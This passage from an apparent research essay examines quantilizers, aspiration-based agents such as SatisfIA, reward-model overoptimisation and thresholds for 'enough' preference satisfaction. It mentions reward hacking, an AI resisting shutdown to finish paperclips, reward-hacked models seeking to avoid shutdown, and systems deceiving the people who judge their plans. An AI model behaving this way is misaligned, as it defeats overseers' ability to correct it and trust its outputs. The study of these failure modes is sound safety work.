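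*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, is less optimistic. It notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of deciding when it improves itself or builds new agents. The two points are compatible, because the base distribution makes such a change unlikely without giving the agent any reason to avoid it. A self-improving AI would make many decisions of this kind, and a base distribution drawn from the actions of AI engineers would offer little protection, since building better optimisers is part of their job.

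Developers also have practical reasons to hesitate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizers and satisficers won't be cost-effective, because they limit all of an AI's planning and so make it considerably less useful. It describes an alternative that shortens the period over which an AI plans without reducing its performance within that period. One participant in a discussion of risk-averse AIs, published by the research organisation Forethought, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. One partial answer is to rank recorded human demonstrations by the proxy and train the AI to imitate only the top fraction.

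### Goals as acceptable ranges

Heitzig's project, SatisfIA, drops the idea that more of the measured quantity is better. People instead state a goal as an "aspiration", a range in which certain quantities should fall. For example, a climate-managing AI might be asked to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's economic output.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* sets out the algorithm. The agent's world model has a finite number of states and gives the probability that each action in a state leads to each possible next state. Every step changes the running totals of one or more criteria. The aspiration is a set of acceptable values for the expected totals. This set must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable values is also acceptable.

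An aspiration can allow trade-offs without specifying an exchange rate. A shopper who wants ten pieces of fruit for at most ten euros in total, and doesn't mind how many are apples and how many are oranges, accepts any mix of ten within that budget.

### The algorithm step by step

The agent first has to know which results are possible. It works backwards from the end, where nothing more can change. Let f(s, a, s′) be the change in the totals when action a leads from state s to state s′. The sets of possible further totals are then

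Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ given s, a) × [f(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

V(s) = every mixture of the sets Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the set of expected totals that the agent can still achieve after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the set it can achieve from s before choosing an action. With one criterion, V(s) is the interval between the lowest and highest of these totals. With several criteria, V(s) can have a very complicated shape, so the algorithm replaces it with a simpler shape that fits inside. For two criteria, this is a triangle whose corners are the expected totals of three reference policies.

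At each step, the agent then does the following:

1. It chooses one candidate action freely from all its actions, using whatever safety criteria its designers have given it. It also chooses a candidate for each corner of the triangle, so that it can compensate if the free choice would push the expected totals out of range.
2. For each candidate, it shifts the aspiration and, if necessary, shrinks it until everything inside is achievable after that action.
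3. It finds probabilities for the candidates that keep the average of these adjusted aspirations inside the current one. Among the possible probabilities, it uses those that make the free choice as likely as possible, and then draws an action.
4. When it sees which state the action has led to, it works out the aspiration for the remaining steps and begins again.

Suppose an agent has ten turns in a fruit shop and on each turn can buy one orange, one apple or nothing. Its aspiration is an expected total of three to five oranges and two to four apples. The reference policies are to buy only oranges, only apples or nothing at all, so the corners of the triangle are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0). Everything in the aspiration is possible, because even five oranges and four apples take only nine turns. Leaving out the gradual shrinking for the moment, the first few turns might go like this:

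| Last action | Turns left | Further oranges | Further apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Bought an orange | 9 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Bought an apple | 8 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Bought nothing | 7 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 |

So far the agent could choose freely each turn. If it skipped another turn, it would have only six left, too few to collect four oranges and three apples. The algorithm would adjust the aspiration for skipping, and would let the agent skip only as often as it could while still meeting the average.

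The algorithm can also deliberately shrink the aspiration until it is a single point. In a ten-step task with two criteria, the suggested schedule removes a tenth of the original area at every step, which spreads the agent's freedom evenly over the task. If the point for the last turn is 0.6 oranges and 0.3 apples, the agent buys an orange with 60 per cent probability, an apple with 30 per cent, and otherwise nothing.

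The guarantee applies to averages, so a single run can miss the range. Suppose the shop has a 50% chance of having oranges on the first turn and always has them later. If the agent tries to buy one on the first turn, the algorithm subtracts the expected gain of half an orange from the aspiration, whether or not the purchase succeeds. The agent then aims for 2.5 to 4.5 more. Its expected total can be as high as 5.5 if it got the first orange, or as low as 2.5 if it didn't.

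People can avoid this by using events as criteria. For example, a criterion can equal 1 if the agent ends up with three to five oranges and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is then the probability of success, and the aspiration could be a probability of at least 90 per cent. Similarly, people could ask a health-planning AI for at least a 95 per cent chance of sound care for everyone and at most a 1 per cent chance of a budget crisis, provided both can be achieved together.

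### Safety criteria as the tie-breaking rule

There are usually many policies that fulfil an aspiration, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose among candidate actions. One criterion, the disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given state, whether through malfunction or on purpose. If the effects of its actions are deterministic and they could lead to 1,024 different histories, the disordering potential is 10 bits. If only one history is possible, it is zero. An agent that prefers a low disordering potential has a reason to avoid gaining the kind of power that Turner and Tadepalli worry about.

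Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, which it might have learned by watching people. This default policy resembles a quantilizer's base distribution. A third criterion could favour actions that make the final totals less variable.

The agent adds up the weighted safety criteria into a single loss and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × loss), where β controls how strongly it favours the safer actions. If β is 1 and the two available actions have losses of 1 and 3, it picks the safer one about 88 per cent of the time. It doesn't always take the action that scores best on safety because the safety criteria are proxies too, and optimising hard for them could have unintended results.

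Harmful ways of fulfilling a goal may not be rare, so SatisfIA doesn't rely on random choice alone. This answers part of Turner's argument about satisficers. In the earlier example of a hundred health plans, a suitable safety criterion can still favour the ten that do not begin with the AI taking control of the national budget. But someone has to think of that criterion and give it enough weight.

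### Computing cost and tests

Preparing the agent takes computation proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. After that, the computation needed for each decision doesn't depend on the number of states. It grows in proportion to the number of actions and, for the simplest aspirations, at most with the fourth power of the number of criteria, so doubling the criteria could require up to sixteen times as much computation per decision.

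Heitzig and his co-authors could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, so they measured it. They generated random environments with ten time steps, two actions in each state and two possible results of each action, and ran 1,000 simulations for each number of criteria from one to eight. For d criteria, the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average, which is fewer than seventeen for eight criteria.

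In another test, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid for ten steps, with two criteria whose values depended on the square it reached. The aspiration shrank smoothly, and the final point lay inside the original range. This was a single run in a tiny world that the agent knew perfectly. Nobody could list every state of a national health system, so a practical version would have to learn approximate reference policies. Preliminary experiments with one criterion suggest that this can work.

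With one criterion, one reference policy minimises it and the other maximises it. The agent therefore works out a maximising plan to know what is possible, though it does not set out to follow that plan. This could matter in a self-improving system, because one change to the final selection step would turn the agent into a maximiser. SatisfIA assumes that designers will hard-code the decision algorithm and keep it separate from anything the system learns. The project has not tried to solve the problem of an agent that gets another system to do the maximising.

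### When the model of the world is wrong

A wrong model affects the two designs differently. A quantilizer uses its model to rank actions, so a wrong model makes it less useful. But even if an adversary chose the ranking, the expected cost would be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof of this limit uses only the cap on each action's probability.

An aspiration-based agent's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose the agent believes that only half of the oranges it orders will arrive, so it orders six, expecting to get three. If all six arrive, that is outside its range of three to five. The algorithm won't correct the mistake along the way, because it subtracts what the model predicted rather than what arrived. The agent also uses this model to calculate its disordering potential, so a serious error could make it both miss its goal and fail the safety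 criterion.

An aspiration-based agent doesn't need a trusted distribution over actions. Its designers need to know which quantities matter and what range is acceptable for each, which may be easier to specify than a trusted distribution when no person has ever carried out the task. They also have to choose the safety criteria and their weights. A quantilizer's designers need a full utility function and a base distribution, which also serves as the tie-breaking rule.

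SatisfIA argues that its approach handles Goodhart's law better than satisficing does, because a satisficer still pushes an objective upwards until it reaches a certain value. The approach does put less pressure on the measure, but target ranges can omit things people care about, just as a utility function can. An AI could keep warming and economic output within their ranges and still ruin the countryside, so protection against such harms depends on the safety criteria.

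### Related designs from 2026

*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) develops a design based on the economist Reinhard Selten's theory of how people adjust their aspirations. The agent has an aspiration level for each goal, and a survival floor below which no level may fall. If it can meet all its current levels and a higher one is feasible, it raises the level of its most urgent goal. If it can meet its current levels but no higher ones, it keeps them and settles ties by the order of its priorities, or chooses a cautious standby option when it is very uncertain. The agent can also refuse to act.

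The floor and the option to refuse are useful additions for an AI that serves several needs at once. The rising aspirations are less reassuring because they pose the same hazard as Simon's moving aspiration level, at least until the agent reaches the highest level on its scale.

Like a quantilizer, the agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) relies on a trusted source, in this case a human or other safe mentor. The agent earns rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a very large loss, −L, is also possible. Once it has consistently earned high rewards, it has a lot to lose from any untried scheme that might lead to −L. Whenever its expected value falls below a fixed threshold, it hands control to the mentor.

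Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks towards zero, although it asks for guidance less and less often. They also prove that the agent's own policy will not cause an event of any sufficiently simple kind until a mentor has caused one. The agent still maximises expected reward, but caution about the unknown, rather than a target, restrains it. The second result offers no protection against kinds of harm that a mentor has already caused.

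### An AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips

One critic of SatisfIA argued that the danger comes from conflicting goals. An AI whose goal is to make just a few trillion paperclips may still end up in a deadly conflict with humanity. People will shut it down if they learn of its goal, so the surest way to make the paperclips may be to remove their ability to interfere. For this reason the critic considered quantilizers a dead end as well.

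This AI is dangerous because it tries to be certain of finishing, not because it makes so many paperclips. At one gram each, a trillion paperclips weigh a million tonnes, far less than one per cent of the steel the world produces in a year, so the AI could buy the steel. An aspiration can instead be set at a lower probability of success. If the AI needs only a 90 per cent chance of success, and people would leave it alone 95 per cent of the time, it has no need to disable anyone. If they would stop it half the time, the same aspiration gives it a reason to act against them.

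In its reply, SatisfIA accepted that conflicting goals are a serious problem and that a non-maximising design does not solve it. It argued that an AI's goals come, directly or indirectly, from tasks that authorised people give it, so a conflict between the AI and humanity is ultimately a conflict between people. In SatisfIA's view, an AI should refuse an order for a trillion paperclips because making them would probably interfere with what other people want, but the project has not yet found a design feature that would make an AI refuse reliably. For the most powerful systems, it suggests requiring a human jury to approve each plan, and it expects the jury to reject almost every request to maximise something.

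The reply is reasonable for an AI that has only the goals people give it, but it doesn't cover systems like Salib's chest-opening AI, which came to value keys during training without anyone intending it. A jury would also face Armstrong's problem of marketing worlds, in which a planner that searches hard for approval may find plans that merely look good. An aspiration-based planner would be less likely to search that hard, provided it did not maximise the jury's approval.

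The project is also looking for safety criteria that measure how much power an agent has at each moment, so that the agent can prefer plans that need little power. Heitzig's later work focuses on the power people have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an AI that gently steers towards states in which people can achieve a wide range of goals.

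## How hard to optimise: setting the amount of slack

A designer has to choose numbers for a satisficer's threshold, a quantilizer's fraction q and an aspiration range. Too little slack brings back the proxy's errors, and too much leaves the AI hardly better than someone picking an ordinary plan.

As an AI optimises its proxy harder, real value often rises, levels off and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The health-planning example used earlier for quantilizers can illustrate this. In it, officials force people into treatment only 0.1 per cent of the time, but the proxy gives that plan the top score of 10, with reorganising appointments next at 8. Suppose forced treatment is really worth −40 and the other scores are right.

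The AI draws several of the officials' plans at random and carries out the one that scores highest, as in the simple approximation to a quantilizer. This is called best-of-n sampling. The AI optimises harder when it draws more plans.

| Plans drawn | Chance of forced treatment | Expected score | Expected real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 14 | 1.4% | 7.6 | 6.9 |
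| 100 | 9.5% | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.3 | −22.4 |

The best number of plans to draw is 14. The expected score is then about 2.4 below the maximum of 10, and that gap is the right amount of slack. If the AI draws 53 plans or more, people would do better to let the officials choose. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell where the real value began to fall.

### Reward models pushed too far

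*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this curve in language models. Developers often train these models using a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its scores as the real value. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

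They then optimised language models against the proxies, either with best-of-n sampling or with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its score. With both methods, the real score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in real score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures departure from a base policy and is also used in KL regularisation. The constant α reflects how much real value the optimisation gains at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that value later.

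For best-of-n, the real score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best distance is 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers, and the real score falls back to its starting level only at around 24 million answers. If β doubles, the best number of answers drops to about 6 and the maximum gain halves. The constants are invented, but this example shows how strongly the right amount of optimisation depends on the quality of the proxy.

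Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its real score peaked at almost the same distance.

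They also added a penalty for KL divergence. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance without measurably raising the real score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. They warned that this might depend on their training settings.

The same pattern appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with GPT-4's judgements used as a stand-in for real value. But developers cannot yet use the formulas to calculate how much optimisation is safe for a given amount of human feedback. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

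### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a rule for when an agent should stop optimising. They generated many small artificial worlds, including grids, branching trees and worlds with random connections. In each, they drew a true reward at random and made a series of proxies that differed from it more and more. In 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 combinations, optimising the proxy harder eventually reduced the true reward.

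Their explanation is geometric. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, so every possible way of behaving is a point in a solid shape with flat faces. An agent optimising a proxy moves through this shape in the proxy's direction until it meets a face, then slides along it.

A walker who wants to go north but has a compass that points north-east is in a similar position. In an open field, following the compass takes her further north. Then she reaches a wall that runs east-south-east. If she follows it that way, she still makes a little progress north-east, but she is now moving south.

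The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures the proxy's error. For the walker, it is 45 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if this angle is at most θ, the agent should stop once the proxy's gain for each unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its fastest possible rate. For the walker, sin θ is about 0.71. Along the wall, she would gain ground to the north-east at only 0.38 of her full rate, so she should stop when she reaches the wall. If the angle is at most 30 degrees, the agent should stop once the rate falls below half its maximum.

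Unlike a threshold on the score, this rule depends on how quickly the score is still improving. The true reward never fell in any of the experiments that used it, but by stopping early the agents lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The rule is pessimistic because it stops the agent as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ would begin to fall, even though almost all the others would still be rising.

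The rule also depends on a good estimate of the angle θ. If the proxy is further from the true reward than the designers think, an agent that follows the rule may do as badly as one that never stops optimising. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of the true reward.

### When proxy errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty limits optimisation only indirectly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Losses on financial markets are roughly heavy-tailed, unlike people's heights.

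Suppose an AI can raise its average proxy score by 10 points by giving, in a fraction 10/t of cases, answers that the proxy overrates by t points. The AI needs to exploit larger errors less often. The resulting KL divergence from the base policy depends on how rare such errors are under that policy. The table compares a heavy tail, in which the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, with a light tail, in which it is e^(−t).

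| Size of error | How often the AI uses it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, the AI can gain its 10 points with almost no penalty by exploiting one enormous error in every 100,000 answers. The other 99,999 answers are only as good as the base policy's. If the errors are light-tailed, larger ones become rarer so quickly that exploiting them still incurs a large penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real value, and real value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises real value without limit.

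This is another form of the expectation satisficer's 1 in 10^100 gamble, because an average can be excellent even when nearly every individual result is ordinary. If a satisficer needs only a certain average score and breaks ties by staying close to its base policy, rare, enormous errors let it reach its threshold with the least departure from that policy. A quantilizer's cap on each action limits this damage.

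Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. They note that this agent could represent a satisficer. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to real value and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average real value back to what it would be with no threshold.

For example, suppose 10 per cent of plans are worth 10 and the rest are worth 0. The proxy scores most plans correctly, but it overrates one in a hundred, good and bad alike, by 100 points. A threshold of 10 admits all the good plans and a few bad ones, so the average real value is about 9.2. A threshold of 50 admits only the overrated plans, nine out of ten of which are worthless, so the average falls to 1. A designer who raised the threshold to be more certain of a good result would then do no better than picking a plan at random.

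To test whether reward models behave like this, Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores that two openly available models gave to up to 30,000 texts at a time, and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The results were consistent with light tails. But Gao and colleagues had found that real value fell in their experiments, which should not happen with light-tailed errors that are unrelated to real value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably related to real value. For example, if a proxy's scores are precise for outstanding and terrible answers but very noisy for mediocre ones, the highest scores will mostly go to mediocre answers.

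Limiting the score of every answer removes the heavy tail, but it can also remove information people care about. For example, if the score of an AI that trades shares stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the AI will ignore the difference between a bad day and bankruptcy. For a proxy of human welfare, an upper limit seems much safer than a lower one.

### Setting the level in language models

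Two methods from 2025 set the amount of optimisation when a language model answers a question, without retraining it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea of satisficing to several goals at once. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one goal, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold.

To choose a threshold for harmlessness, the researchers generated answers to test questions, scored them with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. They set the threshold at −12 because GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the answers that scored −12 or more to be harmless. The main test measured how often GPT-4 rated a method's answers at least as helpful as the ordinary model's. On this measure, SITAlign beat a leading method that maximises a weighted combination of goals by 22.3 per cent. The other method did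 better on harmlessness, as one would expect if it kept optimising harmlessness past the threshold.

The results show that an AI that accepts enough of one good can provide more of another. They don't show that 90 per cent is enough harmlessness. The threshold also applies to an expected score rather than to each answer. SITAlign still maximises its main goal, so it remains vulnerable to errors in the proxy for that goal. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation.

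*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) addresses over-optimisation with an algorithm called HedgeTune. Best-of-n selection picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of n answers, and HedgeTune finds the value of n that gives the highest real value. To do this, it needs a set of answers that have both a proxy score and a real one. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the top one.

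One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single question and a proxy that was wrong only about the top-scoring ones. With errors in just the top 5 per cent, the softer method achieved about 10 per cent more real value than ordinary best-of-n once there were around 50 answers to choose from. Other experiments used proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Whenever real value rose and then fell, tuning found a setting at or near the peak. When a proxy was always at odds with real value, the best setting was to ignore it.

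A search for the peak is simplest if there is only one, but that is a safe assumption only if real value changes direction at most once as the score rises. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem without this condition, which says that under best-of-n, real value either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once as n grows, provided real values are bounded and never negative. A counterexample shows that the theorem is too general. Suppose plans in the bottom 90 per cent by score are worthless and those above them are good, except that within the top 1 in 10,000 only the top 1 in 10 million are good. An AI's chance of getting a good plan rises to about 90 per cent when it draws 1,000 plans, falls to about 3 per cent with 300,000, and rises again to nearly 100 per cent with a billion.

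### Whether language models keep to a target

Even a well-chosen target is useful only if the AI keeps to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, would do so. In one task, a model had to keep a quantity close to a target despite random changes. Each turn, the model chose how much to add. It earned one point for every unit it added, but once the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of distance. Each run lasted 100 turns, and each model did every task ten times.

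Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often managed well for a while and then let one grow out of control. In one run, GPT-4o mini added more and more to the second quantity. On turn 99, it added 325 units when the total was already more than 10,000 above the target, gaining 325 points but losing about 110,000.

In another task, the models had to divide ten units a turn between two goods, each of which became less valuable as it accumulated. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by splitting the units fairly evenly, but from turn 11 it gave them all to the first good. By the end it had 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. A hint about the need for balance improved the results but did not prevent the failure.

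Restraint would have earned these models far more reward, so they were not over-optimising it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a language model may continue the pattern of its own recent actions, so that a few increases in a row lead to more, or that training may leave models with a tendency to maximise. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and the paper gives examples of the failures without calculating how often they happened. The tests also covered only two small models, which are weak evidence about much more capable ones.

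Telling a model what counts as enough does not guarantee that it will stop there. *SimulCost* (2026) tests language models on running physics simulations, where every attempt costs money. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases where a model reached an acceptable result early but kept looking for the optimum, despite being explicitly told that each attempt added to the cost. In other cases, models stopped too soon, accepting a result without checking for signs that it was wrong.

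### How conservative an AI should be

In a 2020 post, *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, Armstrong asked how to choose a quantilizer's q, or a similar setting that controls how pessimistic an agent is. Some setting between the two extremes is probably better than either, but Armstrong found no principled way to choose it.

He described two possible curves of real value against q. In one, real value collapses if q falls below a certain point. In the other, q has to be below that point to do any good, and can be very low before problems appear. Nobody knows which curve applies, because drawing either one requires the true utility function. The designers may be unable to rule out either curve, and no single setting is safe and useful under both. The curve might also have several peaks.

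The health-planning example has the same problem. Suppose the designers know how often officials choose each plan and how the proxy scores it, but not how bad forced treatment really is.

| Real value of forced treatment | Best number of plans to draw | Real value with 2 plans | Real value with 14 plans | Real value with 27 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 27 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| −40 | 14 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
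| −400 | 2 | 5.2 | 1.9 | −3.0 |

The scores are identical in all three rows, so studying the proxy would not show which row is true. The right amount of slack is about 2.1 points in the first row and 4.0 in the last. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that critical points should appear as large gaps between the scores of neighbouring options. Here the gap between reorganising appointments and forced treatment is 2 points in every row, whether forced treatment is a moderate mistake or a catastrophe.

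Drawing too many plans is a worse mistake here than drawing too few. Drawing 2 plans when 27 would have been best loses 1.6 points, while drawing 27 when 2 would have been best loses 8.2. This favours too much slack over too little, but only because the worst plan is so much worse than the others. If inaction could be equally disastrous, caution would not have this advantage. In Armstrong's example, an AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons, and the button might either start a launch or cancel one.

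*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* argues that anyone who recommends a cautious rule, such as preparing for the worst case, needs a reason to think it will work, and could use that reason to assign probabilities to the possibilities. If the three rows are equally likely, the best number of plans is 5, whereas preparing for the worst case gives 2. Using probabilities is better if they are reasonable, but the calculation can include only the errors that someone has thought of. If nobody has imagined that forced treatment could be worth −400, the calculation will give that possibility no weight.

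### Whether limits cost too much

Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping experiments support the prediction in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that quantilizers and satisficers won't be cost-effective. In about four out of five cases, the true reward never fell however hard the agent optimised, so limiting optimisation could only reduce it. The early-stopping rule gave up a lot of reward because it had to protect against every error within the angle θ.

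When designers can check real value, the objection is much weaker. Past the peak of the curve, optimising less improves the result, and the AI gives up only a higher score on a faulty measure. Khalaf and colleagues' tuned models did better than ones that always took the top answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar gain on school-level maths problems. The accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, but a method that treated uncertain answers pessimistically kept improving. In that experiment, caution let the researchers make good use of more computing power.

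How much is lost by setting a limit therefore depends largely on how well people can locate the proxy's errors. Maths problems have known answers, and researchers can judge thousands of chat replies. Google DeepMind's report covers much more capable systems, whose plans people may not be able to judge. A limit for those systems might have to be as pessimistic as the early-stopping rule. The report's prediction is plausible for them, but it doesn't apply to satisficing in general.

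Developers may also overestimate how much they lose by limiting optimisation. If a company judges its AI by the proxy, every limit will look like a loss, even one that makes the AI more useful. In the first table, drawing 14 plans instead of 100 lowers the proxy score by 0.6 points but doubles the real value.

The same experiments give some support to Google DeepMind's preferred alternative, an AI that plans over a shorter period. Karwowski and colleagues found that over-optimisation was less severe in agents that gave less weight to the future. Planning over a shorter period would suit many limited tasks, but an AI responsible for a population's health has to take into account results decades away.

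### When the system changes itself

These experiments increased the optimisation against a fixed proxy, and the system being optimised did not redesign itself. A self-improving AI may change what kinds of plan it considers, which changes the best amount of slack. Suppose a rewrite makes the health-planning AI more inventive, so that the share of its plans involving forced treatment rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent and the share that reorganise appointments falls from 9.9 to 9 per cent. If forced treatment is worth −40, drawing 14 plans now gives a real value of 1.2 instead of 6.9. The best number to draw is now 1, which means not using the score at all. A setting that was right before the rewrite would be harmful after it, even though the proxy, the threshold and the AI's stated goal had not changed.

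Gao and colleagues found that the larger language model did not reach its peak any sooner than the smaller one, which is mildly encouraging. But they compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. The researchers warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that could. Such a system might look for ways to deceive the people who judged its plans, as in Armstrong's siren worlds, and designers would rely on those people's judgements to find the peak.

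Faulty rewards are already a problem in training loops where language models improve themselves. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these loops usually reduce feedback to a single score and repeatedly update the model on it. It also describes a finding that models trained to exploit the scoring of harmless tasks, such as writing poetry, can go on to express a desire for dictatorship or try to avoid being shut down. If so, over-optimisation can lower the quality of the next answer and may also change what later versions of the system try to do.

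Developers can reduce the problem by correcting the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers divide the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, and train a new reward model on fresh human judgements before each one, the final real score rises by β × d × log k. This assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested. The gain grows slowly, since going from 10 rounds to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10.

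Karwowski and colleagues propose using their stopping rule to decide when to ask for such judgements. An agent would optimise while every plausible version of the true reward was still rising, then stop and collect more information before going further. A self-improving system could naturally make this check at each rewrite. But for decisions that people cannot reverse, the check would have to use predicted results, because nobody can try several futures on a whole population and return to the best one.

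## What level of satisfied preferences is enough, and whether it is wrong to stop there

Optimising a proxy for people's preferences makes them better off up to a point, after which further optimisation makes them worse off. An AI that stops before that point could still have made them better off, so anyone who wants it to stop early needs a separate account of what level of satisfied preferences is enough.

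In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka (2014) distinguishes two accounts of when an outcome is good enough. It may be above an absolute level of goodness, or it may be reasonably close to the best outcome the agent could bring about. For an AI whose abilities never change, the two accounts can accept the same outcomes. If the best score it can achieve is 100, for example, "at least 80" and "at least 80 per cent of the best" both require a score of at least 80.

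Absolute and comparative thresholds give different results when the AI improves itself. Suppose both start at 80 out of a best achievable score of 100, and a rewrite raises the best achievable score to 1,000. The absolute threshold stays at 80, so the gap between it and the best achievable score grows from 20 points to 920. The comparative threshold, set at 80% of the best achievable score, rises to 800 and will rise again after the next rewrite, so the AI keeps pushing for more, as it would with Simon's moving aspiration level. An absolute threshold lets the AI stop, but if someone set it before the rewrite, the AI might leave a cure for dementia unused because people already had enough by the standards of that time.

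### A threshold for each person or for everyone together

Suppose an AI serves three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe. It scores each plan from 0 to 10 on how fully it would meet each person's extrapolated preferences. Its designers could require a plan's scores to total at least 18, or require a score of at least 6 for each person.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Enough in total | Enough for each person |
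|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | No | No |
| A | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 | Yes | No |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 | Yes | No |

Plan A is adequate in total but leaves Chloe hardly better off than she is now. In a population of millions, the total could be adequate even if a great many people were in her position. The threshold for each person rules out plan A, but it also rules out plan C, which gives Chloe one point less than plan B but Ana and Ben eight points more between them.

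Adding up people's scores also requires a common scale. If the AI mistakenly doubled all of Ana's scores, a plan worth 7 to her and 2 to each of the other two people would appear to total 18 instead of 11. With separate thresholds, the AI only has to know whether each person has reached their own level, although whoever sets those levels still has to compare people to set them fairly.

Both kinds of threshold go wrong if the AI can affect who exists. It could reach a total of 18 with ninety people who score 0.2 each. A threshold for each person counts only those who exist, so the easiest way to ensure that everyone has at least 6 may be to prevent people like Chloe from being born. Designers would have to decide separately how an AI is allowed to influence the size of the population.

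The scores also need a zero point. The table uses the same zero for everyone, but the designers might instead measure gains from the present and require at least 4 points for each person. Plan C would then pass, with gains of 5, 6 and 4, and Plan B would fail because Ana gains only 1 and Ben only 2. Measuring from the present favours people who are already well off, who would have to wait or even give something up under a common zero.

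*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) uses a scale for whole futures on which human extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. Gambles set the values in between, so a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction.

If this scale were applied to extrapolated preferences, the same future could be enough for one person and far from enough for another. Suppose that even after long reflection Ana would prefer a comfortable, peaceful future to a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the best future and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The comfortable future is then worth more than 0.9 to her. If Ben would take the gamble even with a 30 per cent chance of the best future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction, the comfortable future is worth less than 0.3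 to him. It would therefore meet a threshold of 0.5 for Ana but fall well short for Ben, though they would live in the same world.

### Whose preferences count, and about what

Some preferences concern other people's lives, and these can make it impossible to satisfy everyone fully. For example, one person might love pizza and hate seafood so much that its existence offends them, while another has the opposite tastes. No world would be perfect for both, but both could be happy enough in one where each eats what they like and never encounters the other's food, provided that the hatred isn't central to either person's identity.

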